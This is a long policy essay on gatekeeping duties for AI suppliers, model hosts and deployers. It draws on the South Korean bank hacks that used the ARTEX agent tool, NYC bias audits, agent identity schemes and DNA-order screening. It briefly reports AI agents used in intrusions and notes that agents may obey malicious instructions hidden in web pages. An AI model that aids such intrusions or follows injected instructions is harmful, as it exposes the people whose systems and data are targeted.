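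In the same warning, the NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that ordinary good security could prevent nearly everything it had seen. That is a reason not to exaggerate what better gatekeeping would achieve.

### The attacks on South Korean banks

Between late September and early October 2026, one or more hackers broke into several South Korean financial institutions. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) cites reports that the attacks exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. Shinhan Bank said about 25,000 of its customers were affected.

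The security firm CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). ARTEX is an open-source program that uses AI agents to look for security flaws. Its author, a Chinese security engineer, had published it on the code-sharing site GitHub for learning and research, with a notice against using it on live systems. ARTEX must connect to an AI model from another supplier. According to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026), CrowdStrike said the attacker had used ARTEX alongside models such as Claude.

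It is less clear how much Claude contributed to the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike as saying that ARTEX mainly ran on a DeepSeek model, which the attacker had probably reached through a reseller. The attacker also used Claude Code with models from Zhipu and xAI. Claude Code can run other developers' models, so its presence in the records doesn't prove that Claude did the hacking. But CrowdStrike found that the attacker had asked Claude where criminals usually sell stolen Korean data.

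Each supplier would have seen only part of the attack. GitHub could see that someone had downloaded a security tool, and DeepSeek may have seen only the reseller's account. The reseller could most easily have linked the requests to a customer, but it had the least reason to investigate. The clues to the attacker's identity came from files the attacker had left exposed on their infrastructure, and the published accounts do not mention any supplier warning anyone.

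ARTEX's developer made the program closed-source within days of the report, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). By then other people had copies. For *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'*, Cox (2026) spoke to several who were offering it for anyone to download. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported that researchers found more than 1,400 installations exposed online a month after the withdrawal. At least a tenth of them were found alongside other malicious tools, but some of the rest may have belonged to legitimate testers.

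In late November the FBI was still warning that copies of ARTEX and a paid edition were in use, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). One copy contained a backdoor, so people who used unofficial versions risked being hacked themselves. The security company ThreatBook withdrew the open version of CyberStrikeAI, another AI tool for testing defences, after attackers misused it, but independent copies remain available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

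### What a host can check once weights are copied

Model weights are files that people can easily copy. In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. About a week later, someone posted the weights where anyone could download them.

A simple calculation shows why checks on downloaders seldom contain a popular model. Suppose that each approved person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing the weights publicly, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is:

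0.999 ^ number of approved people

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model's weights stay private when 100 people are approved for access. At the same leak rate per person, the chance with 10,000 people is less than 1 in 20,000. A single leak is enough to make the weights public, so a check that works for a small group of researchers will almost certainly fail for a general release. Banks don't have this problem when they screen customers, because a customer who gets an account can't give everyone else one.

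A host can still check what people upload. It can compare a file with a list of known banned models, but even a slight change to the weights gives the file a new digital fingerprint that no longer matches the list. It can read the description, which often reveals a model's purpose, because someone offering a model that makes fake nudes of a particular actress has to tell users what it does. It can also test the model, but this is expensive for a site with millions of them, and a model that passes may behave differently after further training.

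Some hosts also run open-weight models on their own computers for customers. These hosts can check customers' accounts and requests, as a developer can with an API. A duty limited to this service would not restrict downloads, but a determined attacker could avoid the checks by downloading the model.

### Whether hosts should have a duty

Supporters of a duty can point out that a few sites handle much of the sharing, so regulators would have few firms to supervise. Removal also makes a model harder to find, even if copies survive elsewhere. This matters much less for a professional hacker than for a casual offender, such as a schoolboy who wants a fake picture of a classmate and would give up if it took an evening's work.

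The EU's Digital Services Act already imposes a duty of this kind. A hosting service that learns of clearly illegal content must act quickly or risk losing its protection from liability. This duty works reasonably well for models with an illegal purpose, but poorly for general-purpose models, because the host cannot tell what a downloader intends to do with them. Like other platforms facing heavy fines, the host would probably remove too much.

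Researchers would bear much of that loss. With the weights, they can examine a model's internal workings, alter them and see what changes. They can also repeat an experiment years later, whereas a developer may withdraw a model offered only through an API. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company. Open models also give access to people whom commercial suppliers refuse by mistake, such as a security tester with no public record.

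Whether these benefits outweigh the risks depends on how much an open model adds to what people could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this the marginal risk, and found existing research too thin to measure it for most kinds of misuse. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reached a similar view in July 2024. It recommended collecting evidence and did not call for immediate restrictions.

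Open models have become far more capable since then, and the NCSC now cites them as one reason attacks are cheaper. That strengthens the case for acting before a very dangerous model becomes public. But a host can't prevent the release by refusing the files, because the publisher can upload them to another site, possibly in another country. The developer is the last firm that can keep the weights private, so a rule meant to prevent a particular model's release has to bind the developer.

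## Employers and other organisations that put AI systems to work

A hospital or an employer can see how it uses AI in its own work, whereas a site that hosts a model cannot see what people do with it after downloading it. Organisations that use AI in this way, known as deployers, choose the system, decide how much weight to give its answers, and can stop using it. Several laws therefore require deployers to check AI systems, much as employers check new workers. These are only partly gatekeeper duties, because an employer that rejects a biased hiring tool is guarding against its supplier's mistakes but is also responsible for its own hiring.

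### European duties on deployers

Suppose a Spanish retailer uses software to rank job applicants, a use the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 26*, the official text of the deployer's duties, requires the retailer to follow the supplier's instructions and assign trained people with the authority to oversee the software. The retailer must tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. It must also monitor the software and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

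If the retailer has reason to think the software endangers people's health, safety or rights even when staff follow the instructions, the retailer must stop using it and inform the supplier and the authorities. This part of Article 26 most resembles a gatekeeper duty, because it makes a customer refuse a supplier's product and report it.

The duty to assign oversight is easy to meet on paper. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof. Better evidence would name the reviewer, state what makes that person intervene, and record what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

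None of these duties applies yet. For hiring software they start on 2 December 2027, as do the duties of importers and distributors. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set that date. It also exempts most systems already on the market or in use by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The retailer could therefore avoid Article 26 for years by keeping its old software. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

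### Colorado's right to human review

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that Colorado's law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as similar rules in California. The Colorado law covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a home, a loan or medical care.

A deployer must notify people before using such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it (Yeh 2026, in the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media). The person can then correct false data and request "meaningful human review", according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. A customer whose bank closes their account after a secret report has no comparable rights.

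Colorado's new AI law is weaker than the one it replaced, which never took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that legislators dropped a general duty of care and yearly impact assessments. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a deployer 60 days to fix the problem first.

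Enforcement may also start late. LawFuel reported in June 2026 that a court had paused it until 14 days after ruling on a request by the AI company xAI to block the law. xAI did not have to file that request until the state had finished writing its rules.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has the longest record of enforcing a duty like this. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

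The audit compares how different sexes and racial groups fare. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by that of the most successful group:

0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8

US agencies often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, although it isn't proof. Local Law 144 bars employers from using unaudited tools but sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it may be breaking others.

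For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students in autumn 2023 to search for employers' audits and notices as job seekers would. The students spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that had openings in New York at the time, they found 14 audit reports and 12 notices.

The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it doesn't represent restaurants or warehouses well. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent directly to applicants.

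### Employers decide whether the law covers them

Nobody outside the 391 employers knows how many of them used a covered tool, so the share that broke the law is unknown. If only the 18 that published audits used one, they all met the audit requirement, but if all 391 did, fewer than one in 20 met it. Wright and colleagues call a missing audit "null compliance" because it is not evidence of a breach.

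The uncertainty comes from the city's definition of a covered tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment.

Suppose two employers buy the same software. One gives the software's score 40% of the weight, and interviews and experience 30% each. The other gives the interview 40%, and the score and experience 30% each. The first employer needs an audit, but the second needs one only if it uses the score to overrule its staff. An applicant can't see these weights, and a manager who says the interview matters most may in practice never interview anyone with a low score.

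Employers used this freedom. Of the 26 that answered questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The law may have changed what some employers do without producing an audit that anyone could count.

Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results, because rejected applicants could use them in a discrimination lawsuit. A lawsuit can cost much more than the fine for one violation, which is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Several auditors interviewed for a related study said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

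Colorado could have the same problem with the words "materially influence". Its October 2026 draft rules include a presumption that a tool had such an influence, which would make it harder for a deployer to declare itself exempt. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wants the presumption narrowed.

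### What the published audits leave out

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, collected every audit the researchers could find up to November 2024. It found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a follow-up in 2024, even though an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

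In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios out of 386, but they used a smaller, earlier set of reports and counted individual ratios rather than audits. One audit contains many ratios, and a single ratio below 0.8 is enough to include it in the 53%.

Missing data make even the good results doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Suppose that in the earlier example another 50 people applied without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, it would have selected 40 of 150 women, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If it selected them all, women would become the more successful group, and the men's ratio would be 0.83. Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the real audits and found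 that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, which they consider unlikely. If the missing applicants resembled the others, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8.

Some audits contain no information about real applicants. An auditor may use test data when there are too few real cases, and some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Employers may also rely on data pooled from several companies that use the same tool. A company with an unusually high cut-off score could then publish a reassuring audit based mostly on other companies' hiring.

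### The city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city relied mainly on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the breach. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

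The city had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, including doubts about auditors' independence and the data they used. All 32 companies had published audits, so neither review covered employers that had published none.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is not very reassuring, because it rarely looks for breaches unless someone complains. Applicants seldom know enough to complain, because they can't tell whether an employer used a covered tool. Wright and colleagues thought the city lacked the power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows it.

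The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more use of technical experts. It refused to set up a process for finding unreported violations, partly because of limited resources. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees.

### Giving AI agents an identity

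Local Law 144 was written for tools that score people. An AI agent can also act by itself, for example by sending emails or paying bills, so researchers and companies have proposed checking each agent's permissions before it starts.

Suppose an accounts clerk gives an AI agent her password so that it can pay suppliers. The company's records will show that she made every payment, and the agent can also open anything else she can, including the payroll. If a forged invoice is paid, nobody can easily tell whether she or the agent made the mistake. If the agent had its own account, its payments would be recorded separately from hers. The company could name the clerk as the agent's owner and let it pay only approved suppliers, up to $2,000 at a time. Somebody else would have to take over as owner when she left.

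Outsiders need a way to check these permissions too. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and co-authors propose extending the system that lets an app read someone's calendar without learning their password. An agent would carry three digital tokens: one to identify the user, one to identify the agent, and one to record what the user has allowed it to do. A bank or shop could then refuse any request outside those limits. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and co-authors propose that an agent's identifier also link to information such as its safety certificates, and that it help investigators find out who is responsible after an accident.

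Some binding rules already cover parts of organisations' use of AI agents, although lawmakers and standards bodies wrote them with people and ordinary software in mind. The card industry's security standard, which card companies impose by contract, requires businesses to limit software accounts that can reach card data to the access they need. European payment law requires banks to authenticate the customer for most electronic payments, usually with two factors such as a phone and a fingerprint, but not to identify an agent that chose the purchase. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require oversight and logs when an agent does high-risk work such as hiring, but it doesn't require the agent to have its own identity.

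The more specific measures are voluntary. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity and linking it to whoever is accountable. The US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on the subject in February 2026 and asked for comments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a customer sign a digital "mandate", such as permission to buy running shoes for up to $120, which the shop and the payment company can check. The protocol binds only companies that choose to use it.

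A properly registered agent is not necessarily trustworthy, because it may still obey a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. The spending limit does more to contain the damage than the agent's identity does. Criminals can also run agents without any identity, so the identity check will stop them only if banks and websites refuse unidentified agents.

### How this differs from checking a worker

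An employer can use E-Verify to compare a new worker's documents with government records, but it depends much more on the seller when it checks a hiring tool. Wright and colleagues note that most employers lease these tools, and that neither they nor their auditors usually have direct access to the model's inner workings and training data. The employer does know whom it hired. Applicants have the most reason to look for bias, but they have neither that information nor access to the model.

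The closest European equivalent to E-Verify is a planned database of high-risk AI systems. Public authorities will have to confirm that a system is listed before using it. Private employers will have no such duty. An entry will show only that the supplier registered the system, not that it is fair.

The deployer usually has better evidence about AI agents, because it sets their permissions and can record each action. But just as an employer may ignore forged papers to get cheaper labour, a deployer may prefer not to check for a biased tool or a careless agent, because this saves staff time and avoids creating records that could help someone sue it.

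Wrongly rejecting a tool does less direct harm than wrongly rejecting a worker. The seller loses a sale and the employer must find another way to sort applications, but nobody loses a job merely because the employer cancelled a software contract. Applicants may still be worse off if the tool was fairer than the recruiter who replaces it, and New York does not require employers to publish a bias audit of their recruiters.

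Refusing an agent can harm the person it works for. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser could shop on Amazon for its users, and complained that the agent did not identify itself. Perplexity replied that a customer's agent should have the same rights as the customer, and accused Amazon of protecting its advertising income. Both companies had money at stake, but a blind customer who relies on an agent to use a badly designed website could lose access to the shop if it blocks the agent. A rule that makes agents identify themselves would help shops keep out fraudulent ones, but it would also make it easier to turn away honest ones that skip the advertisements.

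## What a workable duty for AI would need

A hospital can control what its own staff and AI agents do, but someone who wants to attack the hospital will get a model elsewhere. A duty meant to stop serious misuse therefore has to fall mainly on suppliers, and some of them meet Kraakman's four conditions much better than others.

### Which firms meet the conditions

The verdicts in this table concern serious misuse, such as breaking into a bank's computers or training a powerful model for a barred company. Most lesser misuse would not meet the first condition, because ordinary penalties can deter it.

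| Firm | Is the misuse hard to deter by punishing the user? | Does the firm have too little reason to act without a duty? | Can it prevent the misuse, whatever other suppliers do? | Can it detect the misuse at reasonable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Yes. Many customers are beyond the reach of local courts. | Yes. A large customer pays millions, while others bear the harm. | Partly. It can cut off a large customer, who may split the order or buy chips. | Yes for very large orders, no for every small server. |
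| Developer with an API | Yes. Attackers are often anonymous and abroad. | Partly. Misuse hurts its reputation, but checks drive customers to rivals. | Partly. It can refuse requests, but an open-weight model may soon do the same work. | Yes for a few dangerous capabilities, no for all accounts. |
| Reseller | Yes. It attracts people whom developers have banned. | Yes. It earns money from those people. | Partly. Customers it refuses can go to an underground reseller. | Partly. It can identify a business, but not the business's own users. |
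| Model host | Yes for a foreign hacker, less so for a schoolboy whom the police can find. | Mostly. Testing models costs money, and misuse costs the host little. | No. Copies remain elsewhere. | Partly. Reading descriptions is cheap, but testing millions of models is not. |
| Deployer | Mostly no. It knows its staff, and victims can sue it. | Partly. A careless agent costs it money, but a biased tool mainly harms applicants. | Yes for its own staff and agents, no for anyone else. | Partly. It can log what an agent does, but cannot inspect a leased model. |

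The case for a duty is strongest for cloud providers that take very large orders and developers that offer dangerous capabilities, because they have few such customers and can afford to investigate them. Resellers need a duty mainly because banned users could otherwise buy the same access from them. The case is weakest for hosts, because they can't contain a model that people have already copied.

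No supplier fully meets the third condition, because a refused customer can usually find a substitute eventually. But a delay can be valuable. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) urges governments and companies to use the time between a breakthrough and its wider spread to strengthen the systems that attackers might target. If a developer restricts a model that finds flaws in banking software, and an equally good open-weight model appears six months later, banks have had six months to fix the flaws. Once the capability is freely available, the checks mostly burden honest users, so the duty should end for that capability.

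### Why checking everyone produces so many false alarms

The fourth condition depends heavily on how many people a firm checks. In an invented example, a developer has 100 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to serious abusers. Its check catches 90% of the abusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Now suppose the developer applies the same check only to 50,000 people who ask for a dangerous capability, 50 of whom are abusers.

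| | All accounts | Applicants for a dangerous capability |
|---|---:|---:|
| People checked | 100,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Abusers flagged | 900 | 45 |
| Innocent people flagged | about 1,000,000 | about 500 |
| Abusers as a share of those flagged | 0.09% | 8% |

The check is equally accurate in both groups. Abusers are 90 times as likely as others to trigger it, so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is an abuser by 90. Among all accounts, those odds start at about 1 in 100,000, so a flagged person is still almost certainly innocent. Among the applicants, they start at about 1 in 1,000, so one flagged person in 12 is an abuser.

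If each flag took half an hour to review, the million flags would take 250 people a year. One person could review the 545 flagged applicants in about seven weeks. For flags across all accounts to be as informative as flags on applicants, the developer would have to cut its rate of wrongful flags from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

Even among applicants, a flag should lead to more questions rather than automatic refusal, since 11 innocent people are flagged for every abuser. A second, equally accurate check would leave about 45 people flagged, 40 of them abusers. That assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but in practice both might wrongly flag the same applicant because of an unfamiliar passport.

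The calculation also assumes that abusers are a hundred times more common among applicants than among all users. This is plausible if the ordinary service withholds the dangerous capability, because an attacker then has to apply for it. If ordinary accounts provide the same capability, a cautious attacker will not apply, and checking applicants will achieve little.

This calculation therefore supports tiered access, with identity checks only for people who want looser filters. Automatic filters can still screen everyone's requests, because a wrongly blocked request harms the user far less than a closed account.

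### How DNA companies screen orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA already sell a dual-use product. A biologist can order a sequence online to develop a vaccine, and somebody else could order it to build a pathogen. Companies began taking steps against misuse after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

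On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new national policy on screening DNA orders. It will take full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. A university laboratory with a federal grant that then orders a piece of DNA 300 nucleotides, or letters, long must buy it from a certified "Adherent Supplier". The supplier must verify the customer and have the order checked by a screener approved by the standards agency NIST. The screener looks for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins and reports flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI. The supplier reports any concern it can't resolve and keeps its records for at least eight years.

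The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New ones may run only jobs that an approved screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This rule is the closest existing equivalent to a safeguard that keeps working after delivery, something the publisher of an open-weight model cannot provide.

The policy is enforced through federal funding. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves only private customers has no federal duty to screen them, and it may save money by not screening. A later administration could also change the policy without asking Congress.

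Biologists see other gaps in the policy. In Wang (2026), which relays a report in *Science* for the Chinese outlet ScienceNet, Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that it requires screening only for pieces of at least 50 nucleotides. A terrorist could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them, much as a customer could rent chips from several data centres to stay below a threshold. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that people can alter existing DNA without ordering any, and that machines already in laboratories could still be misused.

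Bipartisan bills in both houses of Congress would close the largest gap by covering the whole US market. Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced the Senate version in February 2026, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026). Companies would have to screen orders and customers, undergo audits and help detect split orders. They could face civil penalties of up to $750,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Neither bill had become law when NTI published its analysis on 12 November. Major American synthesis companies support legislation for the whole market, which makes sense because they now compete with less careful firms.

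DNA orders are easier to screen than requests to an AI model. A DNA supplier can see from the order what the customer will receive, and can delay shipment while a biologist reviews it. Someone who asks a model for code that exploits a software flaw may be attacking a hospital or defending one, and expects an answer within seconds. AI developers therefore have to rely more on the customer's identity and stated purpose, which are easier to fake than a DNA sequence.

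DNA screening also has clearer goals than most proposals for AI. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) gives the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants buying DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers. A duty for AI could include similar targets, as well as a limit on false refusals.

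### Microsoft's proposal

On 8 December 2026 Microsoft proposed customer checks for AI as part of a wider plan. Its president, Brad Smith, wants Congress to pass a safety law in the first half of 2027 that would also let the government halt the release of a dangerous model (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*).

Microsoft proposes know-your-customer checks for "frontier-scale compute or elevated access to high-risk capabilities". Providers would identify who is obtaining this access and who ultimately controls it, including the beneficial owners of any company. They would then keep watching for signs that someone has stolen an account, evaded the rules or seriously misused the service. Riskier access would get deeper checks, so a shop that uses a chatbot to answer customers should notice little.

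KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* explains that the checks would extend to intermediaries, so a customer could not avoid them by renting through a reseller. Microsoft says it already checks customers on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, in proportion to their risk.

Microsoft also wants governments to agree on a common baseline, so that a customer refused in one country can't go to a less careful provider in another. The baseline would cover when to investigate more deeply, how to verify customers and owners, what to monitor and record, and how to share information safely. The Financial Action Task Force sets a similar baseline for banks, but banks have often responded by dropping customers in countries that look risky.

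NodoZone's *Microsoft propone controles de identidad para la IA en la nube* (2026) reports that Smith presents the checks partly as an answer to open-weight models, which nobody can fully recall after release. A cloud provider can refuse to run such a model for a suspicious customer. Such refusals help most with very large models, because many people can run smaller ones on their own hardware.

In July 2023 Microsoft pledged to support expanded know-your-customer rules. But in April 2024 it objected to "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" in the Commerce Department's proposed rule for cloud providers (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). The two positions are compatible, since the proposed rule would have covered every foreign customer, however small.

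Critics suspect a commercial motive. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft spent years fueling the AI fire*, thinks the plan looks like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". Checks cost small providers a larger share of their revenue than large ones. Microsoft replies that large providers should share their tools with smaller ones, and that it is ready to. Sharing would cut costs, but a small provider may not want to rely on a competitor's software to decide which customers to accept.

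Market power also makes mistakes more harmful. NodoZone reports that the European Commission has designated Microsoft's Azure and Amazon Web Services as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, partly because it considers switching between cloud providers difficult. A company whose whole business runs on one provider's servers can't quickly move elsewhere if that provider wrongly suspends it.

Continued monitoring can also be objected to as surveillance. To recognise serious misuse of a model, a provider may have to read what people type, including lawyers discussing clients and journalists protecting sources. If US courts treated these records as they treated Mitch Miller's cheques, investigators could get them without a warrant. Microsoft's focus on high-risk access would reduce the number of people affected, but it would not protect a security researcher who has that access and is investigating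 a government's spyware.

The political odds of passing such a duty are poor. KBY Technologies cites reports that the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and would probably veto a bipartisan bill. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, backs the argument that slowing down would help China. But Broadband Breakfast's *Microsoft President Joins Industry Calls for AI Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic Caucus, is preparing an AI safety bill.

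Customer checks may be more likely to be adopted than the rest of Microsoft's plan. In November 2026, the same administration issued both the DNA policy and the rule on foreign data centres, each of which makes suppliers investigate customers for security reasons. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends using federal procurement to enforce DNA screening, and agencies could likewise start by buying cloud services only from providers that check high-risk customers. But as with DNA screening, firms with no government contracts could ignore the rule.

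### Whom to check, and how carefully

The false-alarm calculation supports a narrow trigger. A law could require checks when a customer rents computing power above a threshold, or asks for a capability that tests show gives attackers substantial help beyond what is freely available. Providers would have to count linked accounts together. Regulators would also need to review both criteria often. The DNA policy calls for a review at least every four years, which would be far too slow for AI.

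Firms also need to know in advance what will trigger the duty, unlike Anthropic, which had 90 minutes to exclude foreigners in June 2026. The following month, Smith complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules (Stan, 2026, *Brad Smith: the US regulates AI with no clear rules*). Publishing the details of how a firm detects abuse, however, would help abusers. Monrad and colleagues want enough secrecy to keep criminals from working out which DNA suppliers might let an order through. But the US policy includes a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Honest laboratories need that list, but criminals can use it to look for suppliers that are not on it.

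For the standard of care, lawmakers could use Kraakman and Arlen's combined regime, with a large fine for failing to check and a small one for missing an abuser despite a proper check. In the example of the 50,000 applicants, the developer refuses everyone flagged and misses five abusers. Suppose the authorities discover half of all abusers, and the fine for each one discovered is $500,000 after a proper check and $10 million without one. The developer then expects to pay about $25 per accepted applicant if it checks and $5,000 per applicant if it doesn't, so it has a strong reason to check people and little reason to turn away those who pass. If the fine were $10 million even after a proper check, the developer would expect to pay about $500 per accepted applicant and might stop serving freelancers.

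A safe harbour could remove even the small fine for firms that perform well in tests. Paperwork alone should not qualify a firm, since New York's employers have shown how little a published audit may reveal. NIST will test DNA screeners and suppliers by sending them realistic orders instead of relying on their assurances. An AI regulator could similarly test firms with invented applicants. The protection should lapse if a firm fails a test, and it should never cover a firm that knows its customer is an abuser.

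### Reports, refusals and appeals

If every flag became a report, checking all 100 million accounts would produce about a million reports, more than 99.9% of them about innocent people. Investigators would face the problem that Takáts described for banks. A better rule would require a report only after a person has reviewed the case and found specific evidence of serious misuse. Microsoft's plan separates mandatory reports of defined critical incidents from the protected sharing of near misses and warning signs, which would let firms share information with each other without sending every suspicion to the police.

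A firm that refuses someone should promptly tell them why. About 500 of the 545 flagged applicants are innocent, and many could clear up the matter with one more document. The firm should also have someone who did not make the first decision review it, and offer the applicant ordinary access in the meantime. It could withhold details that would help someone evade the check, but it should still name the general problem, such as an unverified employer.

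Some refusals will need to stay secret while the police investigate. These should expire unless a judge or another independent body renews them. Otherwise an innocent customer could be shut out indefinitely, like a bank customer who never learns about a suspicious activity report. Customers also need to be able to go to court over a refusal that a government privately asked for, since the firm's own appeals team can't overrule the government.

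An outside appeals body would be affordable for a narrow duty. If all 500 wrongly flagged applicants appealed and each case cost $400, the total would be $200,000, or $4 for each of the 50,000 applicants. Appeals from the million people flagged by a check on everyone would cost $400 million.

### What data to collect

A provider that rents out thousands of chips needs to know who owns the customer. A provider giving an individual access to a more capable model may only need to know that someone trustworthy has checked that person. A professional body could verify a security tester once and issue a signed digital credential, like the tokens some websites accept as proof of age.

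The credential could also generate a different pseudonym for each developer. A developer could then recognise someone it had banned, but two developers couldn't use the pseudonyms to combine their records. The professional body would know each tester's real name and could reveal it under a court order. It would have to guard those names well, because thieves would target it.

This separation makes it harder to notice someone who spreads an attack across several services. The Senate's DNA bill would address the same problem by making suppliers support a privacy-preserving way to detect split orders. Such a system might compare coded orders and reveal only those that fit together. A similar system would be harder to build for AI, because two harmless-looking questions rarely fit together as clearly as two pieces of the same virus.

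The law should also limit how long firms keep data. The eight-year retention period required of DNA suppliers may be reasonable for a record of who bought a dangerous sequence, but it would be excessive for a selfie or for everything a person has asked a model.

### Small firms and the supervision of gatekeepers

A high threshold exempts most small providers, because they never sell enough computing power or a sufficiently dangerous capability to reach it. The rest could use a shared screening service, as small DNA suppliers can. Hopkins recommends expanding the industry of independent DNA screeners. For AI, an independent service would also avoid giving Microsoft or Amazon information about their smaller competitors' customers. Small customers also need a way to qualify. A freelance tester with no company registration could pass a professional exam or provide a recommendation from an established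 client.

Outside services need supervision of their own. Shapira's *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) argues that courts should make it easier for companies to sue outside compliance advisers for negligence, and for shareholders to see documents about the advisers' work. Similarly, if an AI developer relies on an outside firm to check identities and neither is liable for mistakes, neither has much reason to fix them.

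Regulators should test for false refusals as well as missed abusers. They could send out pairs of invented applicants with the same qualifications but different nationalities, as GAO did with job seekers in 1989. Firms could also publish how many people they refuse, how many appeal and how many succeed. Successful appeals would undercount mistakes, because many people give up, but they would still show whether a firm is getting better or worse.

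Sometimes the gatekeeper is itself suspected of breaking the rules. In December 2026 US prosecutors alleged that a chief executive working on behalf of Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China, according to Broadband Breakfast. Paperwork from such a firm would be weak evidence, so a regulator needs the power to inspect data centres and interview staff.

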